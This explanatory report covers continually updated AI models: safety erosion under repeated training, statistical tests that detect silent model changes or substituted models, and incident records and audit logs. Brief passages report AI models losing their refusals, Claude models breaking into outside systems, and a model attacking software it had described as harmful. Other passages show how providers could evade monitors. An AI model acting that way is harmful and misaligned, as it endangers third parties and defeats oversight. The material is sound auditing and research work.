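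Feng and colleagues mostly assumed that the patient population stayed the same over time. A later paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out that the error limits fail without this assumption. People's requests to a coding assistant change constantly, and so do the tests. Cursor regularly replaces the tasks in CursorBench with harder ones, and the third edition more than doubled the typical size of the required code changes. A score on an old edition can't serve as a baseline for a new one, so the developer has to run the old model on the new edition. Cursor did this for the third edition, reporting scores of 38.0 for Composer 1, 44.2 for Composer 1.5 and 61.3 for Composer 2.

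Cursor says it checks each new checkpoint for significant regressions from the previous one before releasing it. It does not publish how large a regression it allows or any comparison of checkpoints over a longer period.

### Whether safe behavior survives repeated training

Experiments have found real declines like the steady 0.2-point loss in the invented example. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let small Qwen models invent programming problems and train themselves on the solutions for 200 steps. Every ten steps, the researchers tested how safely the models responded to harmful requests. Safety fell gradually throughout the training, although nobody had supplied harmful examples.

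*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents for up to 800 steps and also found that safety declined when they learned only from harmless tasks. It declined most when their experience emphasized carrying out tasks. Coding assistants plausibly face this risk, because their users mainly reward them for finishing the job. But a step in these experiments is much smaller than one of Cursor's updates, so the results don't show how fast Composer would change.

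Ordinary fine-tuning can have the same effect. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two small models became easier to talk into harmful answers after training on school math, movie-review sentiment or code. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. Because a model has billions of weights and only a few directions of change affect safety, the first updates for a task like math may avoid those directions, but the curvature of the training objective bends later updates toward them. The paper proves that safety must decline under certain conditions. Whether a particular commercial model meets those conditions has to be measured.

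Researchers are testing ways to reduce this loss of safety. *Unforgotten Safety* treats it as a kind of forgetting and adapts methods that help models retain old skills while learning new ones. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) instead chooses training examples by their effect on the weights, because harmless-looking examples can still damage safety. Meta's separate safety reward is a simpler approach. Developers will need to test any of these over hundreds of updates, because a remedy that removes 90% of a small loss still lets the remaining 10% accumulate.

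A release check that covers only the weights would miss changes in behavior caused by an agent's memory. Shao and colleagues gave a large coding model a memory of strategies from its earlier work, without changing its weights. After three rounds, its refusal rate for harmful code requests had fallen from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the success rate of attacks had risen from 0.6% to 20.6%. *SEABench* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that change over a long period while their weights stay fixed. The developer of such an agent would have to test the model together with its accumulated memory, which may differ for every customer.

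### What a version means when no checkpoint lasts a day

Cursor still releases named versions, such as Composer 1.5, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, when it makes large changes to training, and the live updates happen between them. A name such as "Composer 1.5" therefore refers to a series of checkpoints with a common origin. If a programmer reports a fault in the morning, the checkpoint that caused it may be out of service by the afternoon. When Cursor disclosed the method, it mentioned no public list of checkpoints and no way for customers to keep using a particular one.

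Other developers are moving in the same direction. In October 2025, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) introduced open-source software modeled on Tab's training loop, so the method is no longer limited to Cursor. xAI reportedly updates Grok 4.20 every week based on usage, according to Doolpa's *xAI Launches Grok 4.20* (2026). Aigazine adds that weekly notes on capabilities accompanied the updates during the beta phase. Both reports are secondary, and neither makes clear whether the weekly updates change the weights. In June, Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs Release Notes* (2026) recorded that xAI's documentation also lists model names with what look like dates, such as grok-4.20-0309-reasoning. Like OpenAI, xAI could keep such snapshots fixed while the model in its app changes.

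Cursor is also considering models specialized for particular organizations. Two customers could then use "Composer" at the same moment and get different weights, so knowing exactly when an answer was generated would not be enough to identify the checkpoint.

A developer could make a model's name more useful by defining how much the model can change under it. "Composer 2" might mean any checkpoint that descends from a particular snapshot and scores within 2 points of it on a stated set of tests. An update outside those limits would need a new name and a fuller assessment. Behavior could still change from day to day, but customers would know how far the measured behavior could move. This guarantee would be only as reliable as the tests, and the developer would have to keep the original snapshot to honor it.

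Keeping the other checkpoints need not cost much either. During Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor stored only the changes between successive checkpoints, which came to a few gigabytes for a model with about a trillion weights. If a live update needed 5 gigabytes, a year of updates every five hours would need about 9 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

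## Detecting unannounced changes from outside

Cursor customers have no list of checkpoints, and customers of larger developers depend on release notes that may leave out an update. But any of these customers can send the same prompt every day and compare the answers. Researchers have turned this idea into statistical tests, some of which cost only a few dollars a year per model. The tests can detect that a service's answers have changed, but finding out whether they got worse still requires the regression tests described earlier.

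### Telling a change from ordinary variation

Comparing two answers word for word doesn't show whether a model has changed, because an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently. As Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out, answers from commercial APIs vary even at temperature zero.

The main cause is the varying load from other customers' requests. A server processes several requests together as a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the service is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which concerns a widely used serving program, explains that the batch size changes how the software divides up long calculations, which produces the small rounding differences described earlier. In a passage Willison quotes, Thinking Machines calls this varying load the primary reason that nearly all such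 services are unpredictable.

An outsider therefore has to compare distributions of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) formalize this in *Model Equality Testing*. Let P(y | x) be the probability that a reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the service under test. The tester collects answers from both and checks whether they differ by more than chance would produce if P and Q were equal. The reference can be the same service a month earlier, to detect change over time. For an open-weight model, it can also be a copy that the tester runs from the published weights, to check whether a hosting company serves the model faithfully.

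### Log probability tracking

Before a model chooses a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A token's log probability is the natural logarithm of its probability, so 50% becomes −0.69 and 10% becomes −2.30. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the answer.

A tester can learn far more from these numbers than from the answer alone. If the top token's probability falls from 49.7% to 47.2%, a tester who sees only the chosen tokens needs about 6,400 answers from each period to detect the fall reliably, according to the earlier formula for unpaired tests. A tester who sees log probabilities can observe the fall directly, apart from small fluctuations due to batching and hardware.

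Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a monitor on this principle. It sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back and records the log probabilities. After collecting responses from two periods, it averages each token's log probability within each period. (If a token is missing from one response's list, the monitor uses the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher.) It then calculates the mean absolute difference over all n tokens:

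S = (1/n) × Σ |average before − average after|

Here is an invented example with ten responses from each period and three tokens:

| Token | Average before | Average after | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.70 | −0.75 | 0.05 |
| "X" | −1.20 | −1.10 | 0.10 |
| "It" | −2.50 | −2.80 | 0.30 |

S is 0.45 ÷ 3 = 0.15. A permutation test uses the same data to estimate whether that is large compared with the service's normal fluctuation. The tester pools the 20 responses, shuffles them into two random groups of ten and recalculates S, perhaps 1,000 times. If the service hasn't changed, the real division into "before" and "after" is no different from a random one. If four of the 1,000 shuffles give an S of 0.15 or more, the p-value is 0.004 and the tester concludes that something changed.

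The test needs more than a handful of responses. With three from each period, the six responses can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Swapping the two groups doesn't change S, so at least 2 of the 20 divisions give the same S as the real one, and the p-value can never fall below 10%.

One token is enough to detect most changes because retraining usually shifts the model's probabilities even on unrelated prompts. To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 slightly altered copies of five open models with up to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned some copies, deleted weights from others and added random noise to the rest. They rated each method by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a real change higher than a comparison of the model with itself. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

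| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost of a year's hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the accuracy advantage over the algebra questions is uncertain, but the cost advantage is clear. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and a monitor that sends each prompt once an hour and pools several hours of answers for each test.

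Log probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble detecting low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. In one model, a single step of low-rank fine-tuning changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider, so the same open model at two hosting companies counts twice. Some endpoints entered the study late or left it early, and observation totaled 42.8 endpoint-years. The researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

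The study counted a change only if S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level for that endpoint and also exceeded 1.0. An average shift of 1.0 in log probability means that tokens typically became about 2.7 times more or less likely. The change in the worked example, with an S of 0.15, would not have counted. The study therefore probably missed many small changes. It may also have counted some changes twice, because two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid version of a model.

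Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Open-weight models made up most of the sample, but they also changed more often. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, which mostly offered closed models in this study, had three changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or 0.27 per endpoint per year. The other seven providers had 34 changes in 31.5 endpoint-years, or 1.08 per endpoint per year. Customers who use an open model through a hosting company can't check the weights it is running, as they could if they downloaded the model themselves.

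OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no change over 6.9 endpoint-years. At the study's average rate, the expected number of changes would be about six, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%. This is good evidence that OpenAI's API models were more stable than most, at least against large shifts, but it does not extend to ChatGPT.

In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about changes they had seen earlier. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the four confirmed or denied a particular change, so the 37 changes remain suspected, although jumps of that size are unlikely to be noise.

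### Model Equality Testing

Most services don't return log probabilities. When Chauvin and colleagues queried OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that answered returned them.

Gao and colleagues' earlier method, Model Equality Testing, needs only text. It compares pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they match. It then combines three averages:

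distance = similarity within the reference + similarity within the service − 2 × similarity between them

If two reference answers match at 20% of positions on average, two service answers at 22%, and a reference answer and a service answer at 18%, the distance is 0.20 + 0.22 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.06. If both sets of answers came from the same distribution, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. The tester can again use shuffling to judge whether 0.06 is larger than chance would produce.

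In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the method detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included watermarking and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. The AUC of 0.670 suggests weaker detection because Chauvin and colleagues deliberately tested much smaller changes.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the companies disclosed any optimization that would alter the answers. One was Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

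Each audit cost less than a dollar. For a closed model such as Claude, however, outsiders have no reference weights. They can compare the service only with its own earlier answers, so the test can't reveal changes the provider made before the first answers were collected.

### Prompts on which two answers tie

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper way to monitor a service using only its text output. At temperature zero, a model should always choose its most likely token, and on most prompts it does. On some prompts, which the paper calls border inputs, two tokens are so nearly tied that the choice depends on rounding, and the answer varies between requests. A tiny change to the weights is enough to break the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time.

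They also explain why such prompts work so well. They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the effect of a small change, relative to the noise, grows without limit if the top tokens are exactly tied and shrinks to zero if one token is the most likely.

To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps five that produced more than one answer. The tester then sends each of the five 50 times to establish a baseline, and three times at every later check. With only three answers, a prompt that still alternates evenly between two tokens will give the same answer all three times in a quarter of checks. But the chance that this happens on all five prompts in the same check is (1/4)^5, or about one in a thousand.

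On an expanded version of the earlier benchmark, with nine models, the method had an AUC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The new method costs about 16 times as much per year as log probability tracking, which costs $0.14, but it sends 15 requests an hour instead of one, so the price per request is nearly the same.

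The researchers looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints and found them on 73% to 78%, depending on how many prompts they tried and how they handled models that reason before answering. They had excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average. That rules out most flagship models, including GPT-6 Sol, which costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

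In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. With so few changes, the true rate could be anywhere from about one to nearly five. The estimate is nearly three times the rate in the log probability study, but the two studies covered different endpoints and counted changes differently. Together, the studies suggest that a rented open-weight model changes noticeably about once a year or more.

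Some of these changes were announced. According to its public changelog, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on January 29, 2026. Customers who relied on the model's name instead of reading the changelog would not have known, much like those who had pinned gemini-3.7-flash when Google redirected it.

### Relays that may serve another model

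Many people reach a model through a relay, a company that accepts requests under a model's name and forwards them to a provider. A dishonest relay can charge for an expensive model and forward the requests to a cheap one.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial relays that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't. They found that 187 academic papers had used 17 of these services. They then tested 24 endpoints at three of the services by comparing each endpoint's answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 (45.83%) most resembled a model other than the one advertised. At two services, for example, "GPT-5" looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On endpoints that the researchers had set up themselves, the method wrongly flagged 3% of checks where the endpoint served the advertised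 model. At that rate, false alarms would explain only about one of the eleven mismatches. Model Equality Testing did less well in the same trial, wrongly flagging 4.67% of such checks and missing 18.67% of substitutions.

A service can pass an identity check and still perform worse than the official model. All three services passed the check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through the relays and 84% through Google's own API. A different model can also score about the same as the one advertised. One relay's "GPT-4o mini" most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, which scores within two points of the real GPT-4o mini on a well-known set of science questions, so a customer who checked only that benchmark would not have noticed a difference.

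*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a cheaper test. It uses five prompts that ask the model to pick from a short list, such as numbers or colors. Each model picks some options much more often than others, even when told to choose at random, and the pattern differs between models. The tester collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from an endpoint known to be genuine, usually the developer's own API, and 50 to each from the relay being tested. A chi-squared test then compares the two sets of counts for each prompt.

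The method then combines the five p-values in a way that gives most weight to the smallest:

T = average of tan(π(0.5 − p)), and combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

If one prompt gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined value is 0.005, which is still strong evidence. A simple average would be 0.4, which would hide the result from the one informative prompt.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, substituting each one for every other. They report the rate of correct decisions for four of the advertised models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and all four rates exceeded 99.5%. Each rate averages 15 substitutions with one honest case, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%. An audit costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, plus 6 to 96 cents to collect the reference answers, which the tester can reuse.

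The test depends on the relay using the same settings as the reference. When the researchers kept the right model but added a neutral system prompt or made another minor change, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time, while some other models often failed. After larger changes, such as adding a long, irrelevant text, GPT-6 Sol failed every time. A failed audit may therefore mean only that the relay adds its own instructions.

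False alarms also matter more when substitution is rare. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identified models from one-word answers to requests like "name a random number between 1 and 100" in four languages. At the threshold where the false-alarm and miss rates were equal, both were 7.3%. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, the test would catch about 46 of them but also flag about 69 endpoints serving the right one, so about 60% of its alarms would be false. An auditor should therefore treat a first alarm as a reason to test again, preferably with a different method.

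The table compares the main methods. Their accuracy figures come from different experiments and measure different things, so they don't form a ranking.

| Method | What the tester needs | Reported accuracy | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | AUC 0.915 | $0.14 a year for one request an hour |
| Border inputs | First token at temperature zero | AUC 0.90 | $2.20 a year for 15 requests an hour |
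| Model Equality Testing | Text, and published weights or earlier answers | 77.4% of typical alterations, with 5% false alarms | Under $1 per audit |
| Relay test by Miao and colleagues | Text, and a genuine endpoint with the same settings | Over 99.5% correct for four models | Up to 5 cents per audit, plus up to 96 cents for reference answers |

### Harmless changes and missed ones

None of these tests can identify what caused a change. New weights, an edited system prompt and a different kind of chip can all shift the answers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the answers with a baseline. In December 2025, it flagged a change at Parasail, a hosting company. Parasail confirmed that it had switched to another hardware provider after a machine failed.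 The change was real but had an innocent cause, and a customer would have had no reason to complain unless the answers had also become less useful.

The same monitor found that the model Kimi K2 behaved very differently at different hosts. In November 2025, it was completely stable at Moonshot, its developer, but almost every check at DeepInfra triggered an alarm. Alarms that frequent provide little information about any particular day.

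An alarm is still useful because it gives a date. The tester can run expensive regression tests at that point instead of every week, and a regulator can ask the provider what it changed, though the provider may not know. According to Chauvin and colleagues, altered system prompts reached users of Grok on X three times in 2025, and xAI blamed two incidents on rogue employees and the third on a faulty update.

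Monitors also miss changes that reach only a few users. When Anthropic began misrouting 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's requests in August 2025, a monitor that sent one request an hour would have had about an 18% chance per day of reaching a wrong server. Even then, one odd response among 24 would hardly have changed the average. A gradual rollout is equally hard to detect in its early stages.

The rule in the 2025 field study may not detect constant changes, because it flags an endpoint for departing from its usual variation. If a developer replaces the weights every five hours, as Cursor can, large day-to-day differences may become normal for that endpoint, and the rule would flag nothing.

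### Reasoning models and chat apps

The tests work best on models that answer immediately, and many current models don't. If a model writes hidden reasoning first, its first visible token follows a long process that varies between requests. Bruckner excluded models whose reasoning can't be turned off, along with some flagship chat models that used 40 to 60 tokens to produce a one-word answer without showing any reasoning. The border-input method failed on two endpoints for the same reason. Miao and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could and otherwise chose the lowest setting, so their results may not apply to the settings customers normally use.

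Changes are even harder to detect in chat apps. A person using ChatGPT can't set the temperature or see log probabilities, and the answer may depend on memory, a web search or the router. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined seven providers that offer both an API and a chat app, and found that none disclosed which dated snapshot the app was using. A tester who finds that a developer's API is stable therefore can't conclude that its app is too, and the app usually has far more users.

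Terms of service can also discourage testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers either restrict benchmarking or ban competing uses in language broad enough to cover it. Cohere explicitly forbids using its service for benchmarking. The clauses at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI are less direct, and an academic who runs a monitor might never have trouble with them. But a tester who did could lose access to the service and have to end a long series of measurements. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for testing in the public interest.

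### Providers that recognize the test

A provider that wanted to hide an update could easily spot a request consisting of the letter "x" and send it to the old model or replay a stored answer. A relay could do the same with the five published prompts in Miao and colleagues' test, and they list this as a problem for future work.

Testers can respond by using ordinary-looking questions and changing them often. Bruckner argues that nobody can block every way of asking for a random color, but did not test whether rewording the question changes a model's preferences. New prompts also need new reference answers, so a tester who wants to know whether a service has changed since March can use only prompts it answered then.

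Providers can also make monitoring more expensive without trying to deceive anyone. On September 24, 2025, requests for GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter began to require at least 16 tokens of output, though requests sent directly to OpenAI did not. At GPT-4.1's prices, this minimum raises the annual cost of hourly log probability tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70, which is still affordable. A provider that stopped returning log probabilities would end this kind of monitoring.

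Chauvin and colleagues expect that few providers would fake their answers to a monitor, because getting caught would damage their reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That is plausible for a large developer but less so for an anonymous relay. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 unofficial services that Zhang and colleagues identified, and four of the 17 had already shut down. To detect changes by a provider willing to cheat, an outsider would need evidence that the provider can't fake, such as a cryptographic proof of which weights produced an answer.

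## Tracing an incident to a version and auditing it later

An outside monitor can show that a service changed on a certain day, but not which configuration produced a particular harmful answer. Investigators need the provider's records for that, sometimes more than a year after the event. Some records prove more than others, because a provider can keep a perfect log of one model while customers receive answers from another.

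### What a record must contain

To reconstruct an answer, an investigator needs to know the full configuration that produced it, when it was given, and any experiment the user was part of.

| What to record | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | An alias such as chat-latest points to different weights over time |
| System prompt, in full | One added line can change the answers, as Claude Code's length limit did |
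| Settings, such as reasoning effort | The same weights can answer worse at lower effort |
| Tools and what they returned | A web page that the model read may have changed since |
| Routing decision | "GPT-6" in ChatGPT can mean any of three models |
| Serving build (the exact version of the serving software) and type of chip | Some of Claude's 2025 faults affected only certain servers |
| Time | It links the answer to rollouts and repairs |
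| Experiment group | Two users can get different versions at the same moment |

Suppose a company is trying out new weights, a new system prompt and a lower effort setting, each on some of its users. A customer complains about an answer and can give only the model's name. That leaves:

2 weight versions × 2 prompts × 2 effort settings = 8 possible configurations

If a company independently applies new weights to 10% of answers, a new prompt to 40% and a lower effort setting to 20%, then 43% of answers have none of these changes (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8). That is the most common configuration, but an engineer who tries to reproduce a fault on it will more often than not be testing a different configuration from the one that produced the fault. Only 0.8% of answers have all three changes, so a fault that needs all three would be very hard to find by guessing. Anthropic's engineers faced this kind of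 confusion when different users of Claude Code had different combinations of faults.

The company can avoid the guesswork by describing each configuration once, in a file called a manifest, and storing the manifest's identifier with every answer. The identifier narrows the possible configurations from eight to one.

Because answers vary from run to run, an investigator who has the right configuration still has to run it many times to estimate how often it produces that kind of answer. This requires the original conversation, including anything the service added from memory.

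### Three prompt incidents at xAI

In February 2025, users of X found a new line in the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, telling it to ignore all sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They could find it because xAI let users read Grok's prompt. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

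On May 14, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, and the bot kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to prevent employees from editing the prompt without a review and to set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change.

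The July incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, when xAI updated the code that supplied Grok's instructions and brought back some old ones that the company had stopped using. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler until xAI disabled it 16 hours after the update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that engineers looked for the cause with ablation tests, in which they removed parts of the instructions to see whether the behavior stopped. They identified three lines. One was a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another was an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the last was an instruction to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. This time xAI blamed the update rather than an individual.

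Ablation works well for prompts because engineers can delete a sentence without changing anything else. Three lines can be kept or deleted in only eight combinations, so engineers can test them all.

Published prompts helped outsiders much less in July than the open prompt had in February. On July 10, before xAI explained the incident, Willison examined the published prompt and guessed that the cause was a line encouraging politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later xAI blamed different lines, and Willison found that one of them, about offending people, did not appear anywhere in the prompts' published history. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and he suggested that the company publish each prompt automatically when it goes into use.

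He also quoted an objection from Ian Bicking, another programmer, that a small prompt edit could not push other companies' models into such behavior. If Bicking is right, the old instructions triggered the replies, but Grok's training had made it unusually prone to them. An investigation of the prompt alone would have missed this. To check whether training played this role, someone would have to give the same instructions to several versions of Grok's weights.

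A few days later xAI corrected two other faults by editing the prompt, and this time it published the edits. One fault was that Grok, when asked for its opinion, searched for what Musk or xAI had said. Willison could quote the new instruction to rely on independent analysis, but he had no way to confirm that the service used exactly the published text.

### Identifying the version in a lawsuit

The family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025, is suing OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o contributed to his death. They identify the model partly by its name and partly by dated changes. According to Dataconomy, the amended complaint alleges that OpenAI cut safety testing to rush GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and that in February 2025 the company removed suicide from a list of disallowed content and instead instructed the model to "take care in risky situations".

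The family supports the second claim by comparing Raine's chats in January and April. By their count, he went from dozens of chats a day, 1.6% of them with self-harm content, to 300 a day, 17% of them with such content. No court has yet tested these allegations. Even if the figures are right, they can't isolate the effect of the February change. The *Raine OpenAI First Amended Complaint* dates ChatGPT's discussion of suicide methods to January, before the alleged change, so the change could have made those conversations worse but could not have started them. OpenAI also replaced GPT-4o's weights in late March with GG, the already flattering version that it restored a month later. Raine's condition may also have changed over those months.

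The date on a policy document is weak evidence of when a model changed, because the delay depends on how the company applied the rule. If OpenAI put the alleged new rule in the system prompt, the model's behavior could have changed the same day. If OpenAI used the rule in training, it would have affected only weights produced afterwards, perhaps weeks later.

To separate these causes, an expert would need the saved conversations, the weights from before and after the late March update, and the instructions in use at each point. The expert could then run every combination of weights and instructions on the same conversations and compare the answers. Investigators with access to the same model can also vary an incident's circumstances. The UK AI Security Institute did this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which simulated an earlier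 test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people's software. In the simulations, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that this would harm real people.

OpenAI still offered GPT-4o through its API in July 2026, but it does not disclose which dated snapshot runs in ChatGPT, so access to the API model is not enough to determine which weights Raine was using.

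The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o confirmed the plaintiff's belief that he was Jesus Christ, and quotes an exchange from March 28, 2025, within days of GG's release. Without a log, "GPT-4o on March 28" could mean GG or the version before it, and both could have been in use if the rollout was gradual. The complaint dates from June 2026, almost 15 months after the exchange.

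Plaintiffs may also struggle to get the conversations. In a separate suit over a man who killed his mother, her estate alleges that OpenAI refuses to hand over his full chat history, according to TechBriefly's *Estate sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the suit identifies the model as the GPT-4o that OpenAI introduced in May 2024. By the time of an exchange in 2025, OpenAI had changed those weights several times under the same name.

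### Incident reports under the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm and is counted from when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved.

| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
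| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. It doesn't have to include the root cause. The company adds that later, in updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. The root cause analysis must describe the outputs that led to the harm and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed.

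A company could meet the requirement to name "the model involved" without identifying the version. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model remains the same model through all its updates, so "GPT-4o" might be enough. The root cause analysis should identify the version, because a company can hardly explain an output without knowing which weights and prompt produced it. But companies report only to the best of their knowledge, and they can state in the report that they lack some of the information. A company that never logged the prompt could therefore file an honest report that omits the most useful information.

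Samwald and colleagues warn that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of a serious incident, and conclude that companies need to document it beforehand. The Code does not list what to log, however, so each company decides whether its records include prompts and serving builds.

Signatories must keep their incident documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. They must also keep descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations, safeguards and surrounding software for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Neither rule explicitly requires them to keep the weights, so in 2032 the AI Office could have a full description of a model that nobody can run. Confidentiality rules protect what companies submit, so a family preparing a lawsuit may never see it.

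An incident can come to light months after it happens. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models, connected to the internet by mistake during security tests, had broken into outside organizations' systems. The company had found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, staff noticed a set that the search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

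Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other incident as serious. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, it would have lost the January case before anyone knew to look for it. The transcripts were mostly records of the company's own testing and training, which it can keep without storing customers' conversations.

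### What each kind of evidence proves

An auditor who examines an update a year later may find a changelog and some published prompts. These are the provider's own statements, so they show what the provider announced and when, and a false one could have legal consequences. But they can be incomplete even when a company wants to be open, as Grok's prompt history shows.

Retained weights let an auditor rerun the old model and measure its behavior. The auditor also needs to know that these are the weights from the time of the incident, which a cryptographic hash can establish. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and with SHA-256, a common method, it is 64 characters long whatever the file's size. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and building another file with the same hash is infeasible. A developer that publishes a snapshot's hash on the day of release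 can't later pass off other weights as the originals.

Hashes can show that two versions differ, but not by how much, because one step of training changes the hash as completely as replacing the whole model. Anyone who guesses a short text, such as a system prompt, can also confirm the guess by comparing hashes. A developer that wants to keep a prompt secret can add random characters to it before hashing and reveal them only to the auditor.

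Hashes are more useful in a public log. Each new entry includes a hash of the entries before it, so altering an old entry would change every later one. Outside organizations keep copies and compare them, so the developer can't rewrite the log or show different versions to different people unnoticed. Web browsers already rely on similar logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

A log can cover individual answers without making them public. The developer hashes the record of every answer, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. A million records take 20 rounds of pairing, because 2^20 is just over a million. The developer publishes only the final hash. To prove later that a record existed on the day the hash was published, it supplies the record and 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes. A court can recalculate the final hash from these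 without seeing anyone else's data.

None of this stops a provider from logging one model and serving another. Suppose a company passes an audit with snapshot A and publishes its hash. At busy times, its router sends a fifth of requests to a cheaper model, B, but the software still writes "A" in every record. An auditor would find that the stored copy of A matches the hash, that nobody has altered the log, and that A behaves as it did in the original tests, even though a fifth of the records from busy times are false. This could also happen by accident, as when Anthropic's router sent requests to the wrong servers. Chauvin and colleagues point out that regulators who assess a model at the start assume that the API will keep serving it.

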